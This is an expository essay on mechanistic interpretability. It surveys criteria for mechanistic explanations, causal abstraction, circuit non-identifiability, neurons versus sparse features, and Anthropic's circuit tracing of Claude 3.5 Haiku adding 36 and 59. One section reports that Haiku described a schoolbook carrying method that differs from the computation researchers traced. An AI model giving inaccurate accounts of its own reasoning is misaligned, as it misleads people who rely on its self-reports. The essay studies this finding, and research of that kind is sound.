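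A *falsifiable* explanation makes predictions that someone can test. The original paper lists this condition but hardly discusses it. For example, we can easily test the claim that silencing the negative-side unit when x is −3 will give 0, but "the negative-side unit contributes to the output somehow" is too vague to test. It is hard to think of an explanation that fully meets the causal-mechanistic condition but fails this one, since anyone who describes every step has already said what should happen if we change one. The condition is more useful for incomplete explanations, because people can protect them from being disproved by leaving the missing steps vague.

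Of the four answers to why network A returned 3 for −3, the rule and the purpose fail the causal-mechanistic condition. The roles of the hidden units meet all four conditions, and so does the list of weights with the arithmetic written out. A similar list for the mammogram network's 11 million weights seems to meet them too. So meeting the conditions doesn't make an explanation good or easy to follow, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave the question of what does for their follow-up paper.

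### Measuring explanatory faithfulness

Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose to measure explanatory faithfulness by comparing the activations an explanation implies at each layer of a network with the network's actual activations. The more closely these match over a set of inputs, the more faithful the explanation is over those inputs.

We can try this measure on the claim that network B works like network A. For x = 2, the claim implies hidden values of 2 and 0. Network B's hidden unit has the value 2, but its other path, the direct connection, carries 2 instead of 0. For x = −3, the claim implies 0 and 3, but network B has 0 and −3. The measure correctly shows a mismatch, provided that we count the direct connection. If we looked only at the hidden unit, it would perfectly match one of network A's two hidden values, and we would have nothing to compare with the other.

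The definition doesn't say how we may translate between the two sets of values before we compare them. We need to allow some translation, because rescaling network A's weights can change its activations without changing how it works, and a strict comparison would treat the two versions as different mechanisms. But if we may also add and subtract activations, networks A and B match perfectly and would count as the same mechanism, because ReLU(x) − x is the same as ReLU(−x).

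An explanation can also match the network's values and still get the causes wrong. Suppose someone claims that the output depends on the spare unit, whose outgoing weight is 0, and not on the original negative-side unit. Both units always have the same activation, so this false claim implies the right values at every layer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat matching activations as evidence of a faithful explanation, but they also require that the activations be representations in Harding's sense, which means that the network must use them. Silencing the spare unit confirms that the network doesn't use it, so the measure works only in combination with interventions.

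Their example of a faithful explanation is Neel Nanda and colleagues' 2023 account of a small network that does modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. They concede that some other explanations match the model less well layer by layer, and that replacing part of the model with such an explanation noticeably changes its performance.

### Strategies from the life sciences

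If networks have mechanisms, researchers may be able to find them with methods that biologists already use. In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook argue that explainable AI has mostly followed a "divide-and-conquer" strategy, with a separate tool for each kind of user and question. They want researchers to study a complex network the way biologists study an organism, by breaking what it does into simpler functions (*decomposition*), finding the parts that carry them out (*localisation*), and putting the system back together (*recomposition*).

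Kästner and Crook give the example of CLIP, a model that learned to match images with text from the internet. If someone stuck a label saying "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified it as a phone. A saliency map could show that the label mattered, but not why CLIP relied on it. Researchers who looked inside found neurons that responded both to pictures and to written words. Kästner and Crook say that ordinary reliability tests would not have revealed the problem. That seems too strong, because anyone who thought of testing a labelled apple would have found it. But knowing about the neurons gives researchers a reason to try that test, and to expect trouble with other labels too.

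Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, recommends the same three steps and describes a case that includes the last one. Cammarata and colleagues studied the curve-detecting neurons in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. They sorted the neurons in the first five layers into families and traced the connections between them. In their account, simple edge-like filters combine into short line segments, these combine into lines and early curves, and those combine into curves. They then took a blank network, set its weights by hand to follow this account, and showed both networks the same artificial images. The hand-set curve detectors closely resembled the trained ones.

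Rabiza concludes that the account accurately reflects how the original circuit works. Similar responses alone couldn't show this, because someone with a mistaken theory of a network could still build a second one by hand that matches its every output. Cammarata and colleagues have better evidence, since they based their circuit on connections they had traced in the original. A further test would be to silence corresponding neurons in both networks and compare the effects.

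Kästner and Crook focus mainly on what researchers could gain from understanding how a network works as a whole, such as making it safer. Rabiza is more cautious and considers whether networks are genuine mechanisms. Some philosophers require a mechanistic explanation to include every causally relevant detail, but descriptions of networks leave out the hardware. Rabiza replies that these descriptions are "mechanism sketches", which deliberately omit some physical details and are still good enough for most purposes. Mechanists also stop at whatever level their field treats as basic. Machamer and colleagues say that molecular biologists, for example, stop at chemical bonds. An explanation of a network can therefore omit the transistors, but it would be incomplete if it didn't cover how the induction head affects the model's prediction.

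### From a finding to a mechanism

Biologists also have a long history of mistaking suggestive findings for mechanisms. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use the history of neuroscience to identify several points at which researchers tend to conclude more than their evidence supports. Three of these concern the steps from finding information inside a network to describing the network's mechanism.

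Researchers often train a small model, called a probe, to read some property from a network's activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it. In human vision, researchers can decode an object's category from activity in many brain areas, but activity in only some of those areas predicts how people categorise the object. Language networks also encode grammatical properties that they don't need for their task.

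Network A's hidden units likewise encode something its output doesn't depend on, the sign of x. A probe could read the sign from these units without error, because the positive-side unit is active only for positive numbers and the negative-side unit only for negative ones. A researcher who relied on the probe alone might wrongly conclude that the network's task involves telling positive numbers from negative ones.

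**From causal relevance to causal role.** An intervention can show that a part matters without showing what it does. In zebra finches, temporarily silencing one brain region disrupts singing immediately, but birds with permanent damage to the region recover their song. Hu and colleagues say this is because sudden silencing also disturbs the circuits that receive signals from the region. Similarly, when researchers disable an attention head in a language model, later components sometimes make up for part of the loss, so the change in output reflects the response of the rest of the model as well as the role of the head.

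Hu and colleagues recommend stating what a part is supposed to do and using that to predict the result of a particular intervention. Silencing the ReLU(x) unit changes the output for an input of 2 in both networks A and B, so the unit is causally relevant in both. The output should fall to 0 if the unit only passes on positive numbers, and to −2 if it also cancels a subtraction. A researcher who recorded only that the output changed would miss this difference.

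Even if we know what each part does, we may not know how the parts depend on each other. When a mouse waits to make a planned movement, neurons on both sides of a region near the front of its brain stay active in a way that predicts the movement. Li and colleagues briefly silenced one side, and its activity soon returned to the normal pattern. When they silenced both sides, the activity had not recovered by the end of the waiting period. So either side can hold the plan, and one can restore it in the other.

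Backups like this are a problem for researchers who test one part at a time. Suppose a network contains two copies of network A and returns the larger of their two results. Silencing either copy changes nothing, but silencing both makes the network return 0 for every input. Mutual manipulability doesn't strictly give the wrong answer here, because Craver and his colleagues offer it only as a sufficient condition for relevance. But a researcher who took failing the test as proof of irrelevance would wrongly exclude both copies, and with them the whole mechanism.

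Hu and colleagues also warn that every result depends on how researchers measure it. For example, silencing a unit by setting it to 0 has no effect if the unit is already at 0. Their other two principles concern whether to study neurons, circuits or something larger, and which findings hold across different networks. These principles are relevant to whether rival descriptions of a network can both be right.

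The paper proposes a way of reasoning, reports no new experiments, and doesn't specify how much evidence is enough to cross each gap. But it helps readers see what a particular study has achieved. Work that is mechanistic only in Saphra and Wiegreffe's broad technical sense may not have crossed even the first gap. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition applies to an explanation that has crossed all three.

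### Are the four conditions too strict?

The no-gaps requirement is probably the hardest to meet. Taken literally, it would rule out the induction head as a mechanistic explanation of why a model predicts "B", along with most of the field's early results. Machamer and colleagues require only *complete* descriptions of mechanisms to be free of gaps, and point out that scientists often work with less complete ones. Ayonrinde and Jaburi already treat explanatory faithfulness as a matter of degree, and it would make sense to treat completeness the same way. Researchers could then say which steps they have explained and which they haven't, without having to decide whether the result is "valid".

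Excluding general laws is easier to defend, because a law about what networks do needn't describe how a particular one does it, but some questions call for a general answer. Tracing the steps for one input after another would never settle why network A never returns a negative number. A better explanation is that ReLU never gives a negative result, and adding non-negative numbers never gives one either. This covers every input and every network with the same kind of design. It doesn't cover network B, which subtracts, so network B must avoid negative outputs for some other reason. Biologists also combine laws with mechanisms. Machamer and colleagues mention that neurobiologists use Ohm's law to describe some of the activities by which nerve cells communicate, although no law describes how proteins bind to DNA.

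The conditions less clearly exclude explanations by training history. Suppose we explain network B's weights by describing how each round of training changed them. The changes really happened, each led to the next, and we could test the explanation by training the network again with different data. The explanation is also about the network, not the surrounding system. So it seems to meet all four conditions, though Ayonrinde and Jaburi write throughout about mechanisms inside a trained model. Their measure of faithfulness can't assess it, because a training history doesn't by itself specify what the activations should be for a given input.

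Craver and colleagues use Salmon's distinction between *etiological* explanations, which describe what led to something, and *constitutive* ones, which describe its parts and how they interact. A worm's evolution and the firing of its neurons both help explain why it backs away from a touch, and neither explanation replaces the other. Mechanistic interpretability has mostly offered constitutive explanations. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) argues that a mathematical theory of how networks learn could add etiological ones by explaining how and why mechanisms form during training. Such a theory could also better justify some of the field's basic assumptions, since mechanistic interpretability still relies more on human judgement than on compact mathematical principles.

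Ayonrinde and Jaburi expect some explanations outside their definition to be useful, and don't claim that they are worse. They only object to calling them mechanistic, saying we should "refrain from calling daffodils tulips". This is a fair defence of a strict definition if people use "mechanistic" only as a description, but a weaker one if the word also affects which research gets money and attention, as Saphra and Wiegreffe suggest it does. An engineer who traces a network's mistake to its training data may then struggle to get support for the work, even if it fixes the mistake faster than studying the network's circuits would.

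## Whether a network has one correct mechanistic explanation

Several explanations of the same output can meet all four of Ayonrinde and Jaburi's conditions. For network A, a description of the hidden units' roles meets them, and so does the list of weights. These two explanations are compatible because the roles follow from the weights. But researchers have also published explanations of the same network that contradict each other, which raises the question of whether a network has a single correct explanation.

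### One explanation inside the network

Ayonrinde and Jaburi think a network has one correct mechanistic explanation. A network can do well on new data only if it has learned regularities from its training data, and it develops internal structure as it learns them. They call the idealised account of a network's behaviour in terms of this structure its **ur-explanation**. On their view, researchers discover the ur-explanation rather than invent it, and a researcher's explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches the ur-explanation.

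Their argument adapts one that philosophers use to defend the reality of things like electrons:

1. Our best scientific theories make accurate new predictions.
2. This would be a miracle if the theories were far from the truth.
3. So the theories are probably roughly true, and the things they describe are probably real.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply the argument first to networks and then to researchers' explanations of them. Networks also make accurate predictions about new data, so their internal representations probably correspond to something in the world. Similarly, they argue, if an explanation correctly predicts a network's activations layer by layer, and the activations behave like representations when someone intervenes on them, it would be a remarkable coincidence if the explanation were nothing like the ur-explanation.

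They add that ur-explanations are unique, but the argument doesn't establish this. The gas law and a theory of colliding molecules both predict the pressure of a gas, and the success of one is no evidence against the other. An ur-explanation also depends on the set of inputs considered. If network A received only positive numbers, its negative-side unit would not affect its behaviour, and the ur-explanation would leave that unit out.

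Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the *best* explanation depends on what people already understand and what they want to do. They cite Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that one can interpret a network only "at a given scale of precision". Someone who must guarantee a safety-critical system's behaviour needs more precision than someone who wants to steer a chatbot roughly in the right direction. So they seem to think that each network contains one true explanation, which people can reasonably describe in more or less detail.

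### Mechanisms inside mechanisms

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) criticise the search for the "One True Decomposition" of a network. Researchers often talk about finding a network's "true" features or carving it at its joints, which assumes that the network has one natural set of parts, regardless of what anyone wants to explain.

Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs, cells and molecules, and find mechanisms at every level. A neuron's firing is a simple activity in an account of a brain circuit, but it has its own mechanism, in which ion channels open and close. Neither level is more mechanistic or more real than the other. Williams and colleagues conclude that researchers should judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it helps them understand causes, make predictions and intervene. The best division may differ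 between tasks such as controlling a model's outputs and detecting deception.

This is a good argument against insisting on one level, but someone who believes in a single true account can accept most of it, because nested mechanisms don't conflict. If we describe network A's negative-side unit as flipping the sign of negative numbers, and then describe the transistors that do the flipping, both descriptions can belong to one account. A single account is harder to defend when two explanations assign different functions to the same parts at the same level.

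### Two accounts of the same task

*Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi's follow-up paper, opens with such a case. Researchers trained small networks to take two members of a mathematical group and output the member they combine to make. Shuffles of a deck of cards, for example, form a group because one shuffle followed by another has the same effect as some single shuffle.

In 2023, Chughtai and colleagues published one account of how networks do this, and in 2024 Stander and colleagues published another. Roughly, in the first account the network represents the members as matrices and multiplies them, and in the second it sorts them into special subsets called cosets. Each seemed to be a valid mechanistic explanation, but the two mechanisms are inconsistent. Wu and colleagues pointed out the conflict and then worked on an account that would unify the two.

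If two accounts make contradictory claims about the same parts of the same network, at least one contains an error, so this episode is not evidence for pluralism. It shows that an explanation can meet the usual standards and still be wrong or incomplete.

Méloux and colleagues studied how common this problem is, using toy networks small enough that they could list and test every candidate explanation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Méloux's group found several circuits, several interpretations and several ways of matching an algorithm to the network that could pass the field's tests at the same time. On these tests, the explanation of a network is therefore *non-identifiable*, the statistical term for a quantity whose value the available evidence can't single out.

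Some of this ambiguity comes from weak tests. Take the network with two copies of network A that returns the larger of their results. Either copy alone gives all the right outputs, so a researcher who tests only for that could publish either as "the circuit". *Evaluating Explanations* describes two further tests:

- **Completeness:** if we remove the same parts from the circuit and from the whole network, the two should still behave alike.
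- **Minimality:** every part of the circuit should make a difference, at least once we have removed some of the others.

A circuit consisting of only the first copy fails the completeness test. If we remove that copy when x is −3, the circuit is empty and returns 0, but the whole network still returns 3. A circuit that contains both copies passes. It is also minimal, because each unit matters once the other copy is gone. So only one circuit here passes the stricter tests, and it includes the backup. In larger networks, though, researchers can't always satisfy all the tests at once, and checking every combination of parts would take far too long.

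### Different circuits that do the same thing

Bayat Makou and colleagues looked for the same ambiguity in language models. They used five models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights, and a simple copying task. If a text contains "A B C D" and later "A B C", the model should predict "D". They divided the vocabulary into four bands, from rare to common tokens, and added a fifth condition that sampled tokens by their frequency. They searched for the circuit with an automatic method that removed the connections that mattered least. They ran the search three times per condition on each model, which gave 75 circuits.

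Circuits for different token-frequency bands contained different connections, and circuits for rare tokens were larger. But the connections specific to one band also helped with the others, and in all but the smallest model, a core of connections shared by most bands achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeating the search within a single band also produced different circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues use *phantom specialization* for the appearance of separate mechanisms for rare and common words, and think the search method returns one of many interchangeable circuits each time.

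To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they also trained small networks to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. They confirmed that six of these networks used different components for the two rules, and the tests correctly found two mechanisms in those six. In the main experiment, the tests could have missed advantages smaller than about one to three percentage points of accuracy, and the researchers didn't look for specialisation within components.

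The way researchers test a circuit can hide all this. They often keep every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit, including those the search had removed. This raised the circuits' apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

The experiment weakens a common argument for pluralism. All of the connections exist in the model, and a circuit is only a selection of them that is enough for the task. Finding many such circuits doesn't mean that the model works in many ways, just as finding two sufficient copies of network A doesn't mean that the doubled network has two rival explanations. But because other circuits may also be enough for the task, a researcher who has found one shouldn't call it *the* mechanism.

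### When does an algorithm describe a network?

A circuit is only a list of parts and connections. To say what it computes, researchers often match it with a simple algorithm. They sort the network's parts into groups and assign each group to one of the algorithm's variables. According to the theory of **causal abstraction**, the match is correct if intervening on a group always has the same effect as making the corresponding change to its variable.

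Suppose an algorithm adds P, the positive part of x, and N, the size of its negative part. In network A, we match P with the positive-side unit and N with the negative-side unit. If we run the algorithm with x = 2 but give N its value from x = −3, it returns 2 + 3 = 5, and network A returns 5 under the same change. In network B, which computes 2 × ReLU(x) − x, we might match P with the hidden unit and N with the direct connection. If we run network B with x = 2 but give the direct connection its value from x = −3, it returns 4 − (−3) = 7 rather than 5, so this match fails.

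The description "drop the sign", which includes no intermediate steps, is correct for both networks. Causal abstraction therefore allows one network to have several correct descriptions with different amounts of detail, and Williams and colleagues cite it as support for pluralism.

The main objection is that a lot depends on how freely we can match parts of the network with variables in the algorithm. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, point out that a successful match doesn't guarantee that the network implements the algorithm. Consider an algorithm that squares x and then takes the square root. We can match the squared number with network A's two hidden units together, by adding their activations and squaring the sum. When x is −3, this gives 9. If we copy both activations into any other run, network A returns 3, which is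 the square root of 9. The algorithm passes this test for every pair of inputs, though network A never squares anything, because we did the squaring when we matched the hidden units with the variable.

We could replace the squaring with adding 7 and later subtracting it, or with any other step that can be undone. With no limits on the matching, almost any algorithm with the right outputs will fit, as long as the activations keep enough information about the input.

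The obvious remedy is to restrict the matching, but each restriction has its own problem. If we may match a variable only with whole units, we can't describe networks in which a property is spread over many units. If we may also add and subtract activations, the algorithm that fits network A fits network B too. So we have to decide what a network's natural parts are before we can use causal abstraction to determine which algorithm it implements.

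### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

Sun and Toneva ask the more modest question of whether two networks share an interpretation, whatever it is. They count two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To estimate whether two networks share an interpretation, they make variants of each by changing parts that don't matter for the task, so each variant should keep the original's interpretation. They then measure how closely the activations of one network match those of another after a linear transformation. If a network resembles its own variants no more than it resembles the other network, the two networks probably share an interpretation.

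They tested this on networks that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They designed six solutions by hand, four based on sorting the list and two on counting, and made 100 networks for each. On a scale from 0 to 1, networks with the same solution got high scores. The sorting networks averaged 0.43 with one another and 0.01 with the counting networks.

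They also tried language models that complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". Earlier researchers had found that models in the GPT-2 family use a different circuit from Pythia models. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them.

These results suggest that whether two networks use "the same mechanism" isn't just a matter of taste, since the method recovered differences that its designers had built in or that others had already found. But a score of 0.43 doesn't give a clear yes or no. Sorting a list in ascending order and sorting it in descending order are different procedures, but most people would call them versions of the same one. Sun and Toneva define an interpretation relative to a chosen level of abstraction, because a definition without one led to absurd results. Two networks can therefore share an interpretation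 at one level but not at another.

### Features as patterns and as properties

Researchers looking for the natural parts of a network usually look for its features, but they often don't say whether "feature" means the internal pattern (the **pattern sense**) or the property it represents (the **content sense**). Philosophers call these the *vehicle* and the *content* of a representation, and Williams and colleagues recommend distinguishing them because they raise different questions. For example, whether a model represents its user's age is a question about content, while whether it uses one neuron or many to do so is a question about patterns.

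Confusing the two makes **feature splitting** harder to think about. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to rewrite each of a model's activations as a sum of a few patterns from a long list. Researchers choose the list's length. With a shorter list they might find one pattern for dogs, and with a longer one, separate patterns for poodles and terriers. Williams and colleagues say that researchers have no principled way to choose between these lists, but usually assume that one of them is the true one.

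In the content sense of "feature", there may be no need to choose between "poodle" and "dog", because a poodle is also a dog and a model can represent both properties. In the pattern sense, there is a real question about which patterns the model uses, and interventions can help answer it. If changing the poodle pattern affects only what the model writes about grooming, while changing the dog pattern also affects whether it predicts barking, the model uses both. Some patterns that sparse autoencoders find have little effect on a model's output, so they may not be features of the model in either sense.

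*Evaluating Explanations* offers a different solution, from earlier work by Ayonrinde and others. Standard sparse autoencoders measure simplicity by counting how many patterns are active at once, so one active pattern counts as one whether it comes from a list of 10 or a list of 1,000. Splitting patterns into a longer list therefore adds no complexity. The alternative is to measure how much information it takes to specify which pattern is active, which increases with the length of the list. Choosing among 10 equally common patterns takes about 3.3 bits, and choosing among 1,000 takes about 10. A longer list is then worth having only if it describes the activations accurately enough to save more bits than it adds. According to Ayonrinde and Jaburi, this avoids unwanted splitting and makes the list of features unique. But it is unique only under this measure of simplicity, and someone who studies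 how a model distinguishes breeds of dog may still want the longer list.

### Are neurons the natural parts?

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders largely because individual neurons seemed uninterpretable. Many responded to apparently unrelated things, and the leading explanation was *superposition*, in which a network with more features than neurons represents unrelated features using the same neurons. If neurons were the natural parts of a network after all, researchers would have a non-arbitrary way to restrict causal abstraction.

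*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that the neurons of trained networks are already understandable units. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. He estimates that about 90% of these have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He also trained improved versions of an early image network in a wide range of sizes. Small ones had a single neuron for many kinds of car, and larger ones had separate neurons for specific cars. This resembles feature splitting, but researchers do not have to choose a number of features afterwards, because each trained network already has a definite set of neurons.

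Chris Potts of Stanford University said that the essay is little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor*. Two sets of experiments have since supported parts of the essay. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the specialised parts of another Qwen model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Using short descriptions of what each neuron does, a second model could also distinguish passages that make the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy.

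At Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron was active for two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking tool and one about the author of a Gospel. In both cases it pushed the model towards "John" (the tool is called John the Ripper). In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

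This neuron shows why it is difficult to count a neuron's functions. It represents two unrelated things if its content depends on what makes it fire, but only one if its content depends on how it affects the output. Both descriptions are true of the same pattern. Cammarata concedes that his percentages depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as "one thing", and Tigges and colleagues make a similar point about calling a neuron single-purpose.

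The number of neurons is another difficulty. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 models needs per token to keep its error within the same 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. Nobody can follow an account with 286,000 parts, however clear each part is, so researchers would have to sort the neurons into groups. They could do this in more than one way, so they would again have to choose between decompositions, this time at the level of groups.

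Neurons may also be natural parts of only some of the network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream, the running total that a language model's layers read from and add to, where compression is needed much more. Neurons also aren't equally good for every task, which is roughly what Williams and colleagues would predict. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that neurons work about as well as trained methods for steering a model's behaviour, but usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

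### Choosing between rivals

Even pluralists need a way to reject bad explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* proposes a list of **explanatory virtues**, properties that are supposed to make an explanation more likely to be true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi take them from Bayesian statistics, from the philosophers Thomas Kuhn and Carl Hempel, and from the physicist David Deutsch. These are some of the main ones:

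| Virtue | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | The probability the explanation gives to the data that researchers used to build it |
| Precision | How much the explanation rules out |
| Co-explanation | How much better it predicts the data together than one item at a time |
| Fruitfulness | The probability it gives to later data |
| Simplicity | The number of things it mentions, the length of its description, or the length of the shortest program that generates it |
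| Lawfulness | Whether it appeals to general principles |

Deutsch's contribution is that a good explanation should be **hard to vary**. If people can keep adjusting an explanation to fit whatever they observe, its success means little. An explanation E is hard to vary if no small change to it would raise this score:

hv(E) = log(Acc(E)) − k(E)

Acc(E) is the explanation's accuracy, and k(E) is its complexity. Suppose a hypothetical explanation predicts whether a neuron will fire on each of 100 passages and gives each prediction a probability of 0.9. Adding an exception that corrects one wrong prediction raises the probability given to the neuron's actual behavior on that passage from 0.1 to 0.9, which increases Acc(E) by log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits. If the exception takes 12 bits to state, the score falls by almost 9 bits, so the exception is just a patch. An exception of the same length that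 corrects five wrong predictions raises the score by nearly 4 bits and improves the explanation.

We can use the score to correctly reject the claim that network A squares its input and then takes the root, because the extra steps add complexity without improving accuracy. But the score depends on which data we include. If we include only ordinary outputs, the best account of the doubled network includes just one copy, because adding the second makes the account more complex and predicts nothing new. The second copy is worth including only if the data also cover experiments that silence the first.

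The condition also concerns only *small* changes. No small edit turns an explanation based on sorting into one based on counting, so both could be hard to vary. One could compare the two explanations' scores directly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend a related method called *compact proofs*, in which researchers use an explanation to prove that a network achieves at least a certain accuracy. A better explanation allows a shorter proof or a higher guaranteed accuracy. Checking every input gives the most exact guarantee but the longest proof, much as the list of weights is the most exact explanation but the hardest to use. Nobody yet knows how to make the method work well for much larger models.

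When two accounts of a network predict different results for an experiment, researchers can run it and rule out at least one of them. When the accounts predict the same results for every experiment and differ only in how they group the network's parts, researchers have to choose between them by simplicity, and how simple an account is depends on the concepts we start with. *Evaluating Explanations* defines the length of a description relative to a background theory. "Poodle" is a short description for someone who already has the concept and a long one for someone who has to build it out of fur, size and shape. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that the right measure of simplicity for interpretability is still an open question. Until researchers agree on a measure, two of them could know every causal fact about a network and still rank its explanations differently.

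## What a mechanistic explanation should deliver

Researchers who rank explanations differently may want different things from them. For example, in March 2025 Anthropic published an account of how its language model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers such as 36 and 59. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described a different method from the one they had found.

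### How Haiku adds 36 and 59

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the method, which works roughly as follows:

1. They trained a second network, called a transcoder, to imitate the parts of Haiku that process information at each position in a text. It has 30 million features (in the pattern sense), of which about 235 are active per token on average.
2. For one prompt, they added a correction wherever the transcoder's values differed from Haiku's. They also kept Haiku's attention, which moves information between positions, exactly as it had been on that prompt.
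3. They calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer, by multiplying its activation by the weight of the connection. They then dropped the least influential features and grouped the rest by hand.
4. They changed some of these features in Haiku itself and checked whether the effects were the ones they expected.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" describes parallel paths that a model uses to compute 36 + 59. One path estimates the size of the sum, with features for "something near 36" and "something near 60" leading to a feature for "the sum is near 92". Another path finds the last digit, because a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Combining the paths gives the correct answer, 95, which is the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5. This method works without carrying as long as the estimate is less than five away from the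 true sum.

The features that pair a 6 with a 9 work like entries in a memorised addition table. Ameisen and his colleagues show why the model needs this intermediate step. Suppose a single unit adds up its inputs from the two numbers and fires if the total is positive. It should fire only when the numbers sum to 5, so 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must both give positive totals. But 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 use the same four inputs, so their totals add up to the same positive amount. At least one of those totals must be positive, so the unit also fires for a sum of 4 or 6.

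The interventions mostly fitted this account. When the researchers reversed the activation of the features for a final 6, Haiku answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9. When they did the same for a final 9, it answered 91, although 6 + 6 would have given 92. They warn against reading much into the exact digits. In the companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found the same addition-table feature active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's founding, gives 1995, the year of publication. When they replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998.

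If the swap had only scrambled the last digit, it would have produced an 8 about one time in nine, so the 8 is fairly good evidence that the swap did more than that. But the researchers typically tried an intervention at several layers and used the layer where it had the largest effect, which weakens the evidence.

When asked how it had got 95, Haiku answered that it had added the ones, "carried the 1" and then added the tens. Lindsey and his colleagues traced the 95 in this longer conversation and found the same kinds of features as before. They think Haiku's explanation doesn't match its computation because the model learned to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to do addition separately.

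Interfering with the last-digit path left Haiku's estimate of the sum mostly intact. This is evidence that Haiku doesn't carry, because in the schoolbook method the tens depend on the ones. The answers 98 and 91 are weaker evidence, because 9 + 9 and 6 + 6 would also carry a 1. A sharper test would be to swap in a feature for the last digits 1 and 2. A model that carries should then answer 83, because 1 + 2 carries nothing, while one that combines parallel paths should answer 93.

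### The part nobody has explained

On general text, rather than sums specifically, the transcoder's error averaged 21.7% of the size of the values it was approximating across Haiku's layers. For a smaller model, the largest transcoder, run without corrections, produced the same next token as the original model on half of a set of test prompts. With corrections, the transcoder matches the original exactly on the prompt being studied, but only because the researchers added whatever was missing, so the match is not evidence that the explanation is right.

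The method also doesn't explain why attention moved some information and not other information. For some prompts, this is most of what we want to know. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the trace showed that Haiku picked option B because B was marked as correct, but not how it determined that 1945 was correct.

Lindsey and colleagues report that they got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they present are the successes. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), tracing even a prompt of a few dozen words takes a few hours of human effort. Addition is also unusually easy to check, since the researchers could run all 10,000 sums of numbers from 0 to 99. Even so, they mislabelled many features when they first looked only at ordinary text, and they expect mislabelling to be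 much worse for something like refusals.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), a later study of another model, Llama-3.1-8B, supports part of the account. It examined how the model answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" Llama adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. It does not count around a circle of 12, even though it represents months in a circle. When Feucht and her colleagues copied the relevant activations into an ordinary sum, the model tended to answer 14, though it sometimes unexpectedly answered 114. Even where Llama had named the wrong month, the copied activations gave the right sum in 63% of cases.

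They traced the addition to 28 neurons in one layer, in groups that track the sum in repeating cycles of different lengths. A cycle of ten, for example, gives the last digit. This resembles Haiku's last-digit path, but the groups divide up the calculation differently from Haiku's estimates and addition tables. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) objects to the phrase "the addition circuit" because it covers several computations that determine the answer only in combination.

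A transcoder may not always be necessary. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found circuits made of Llama's own neurons that were about as small and as faithful as circuits made of learned features. Using the neurons directly avoids the errors a transcoder introduces by imitating the model, though it doesn't by itself explain attention.

### The same result under different definitions

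On Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher's account, Haiku's weights, the prompt and the arithmetic already explained the answer of 95 before anyone traced the circuit. The circuit is an interpretation, because it replaces that explanation with one that people can follow. It is local, since it covers one prompt, and approximative, since it relies on a transcoder. Unlike in their examples, the features add up to Haiku's output only if we include the corrections, so the easier explanation then contains numbers that nobody understands.

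In Broniatowski's terms, which NIST adopted, the circuit is an explanation but not yet an interpretation. It describes how Haiku produced the number but not what the number means to anyone. Someone with $100 and two bills, for $36 and $59, wants to know whether they can pay both. The same addition-table feature helps produce a total in one text and a citation's year of publication in another, so identifying the feature isn't enough to tell a reader what the number means.

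The account meets two of Ayonrinde and Jaburi's four conditions, because it is about the model and makes testable predictions. It is less obvious that its parts are real, since the features belong to the transcoder. But the researchers could put the corresponding patterns into Haiku and make it treat a 6 as a 9, which is the kind of misrepresentation Harding's conditions call for. The account is only partly complete, because the corrections and the unexplained attention violate the no-gaps requirement if we take that requirement literally.

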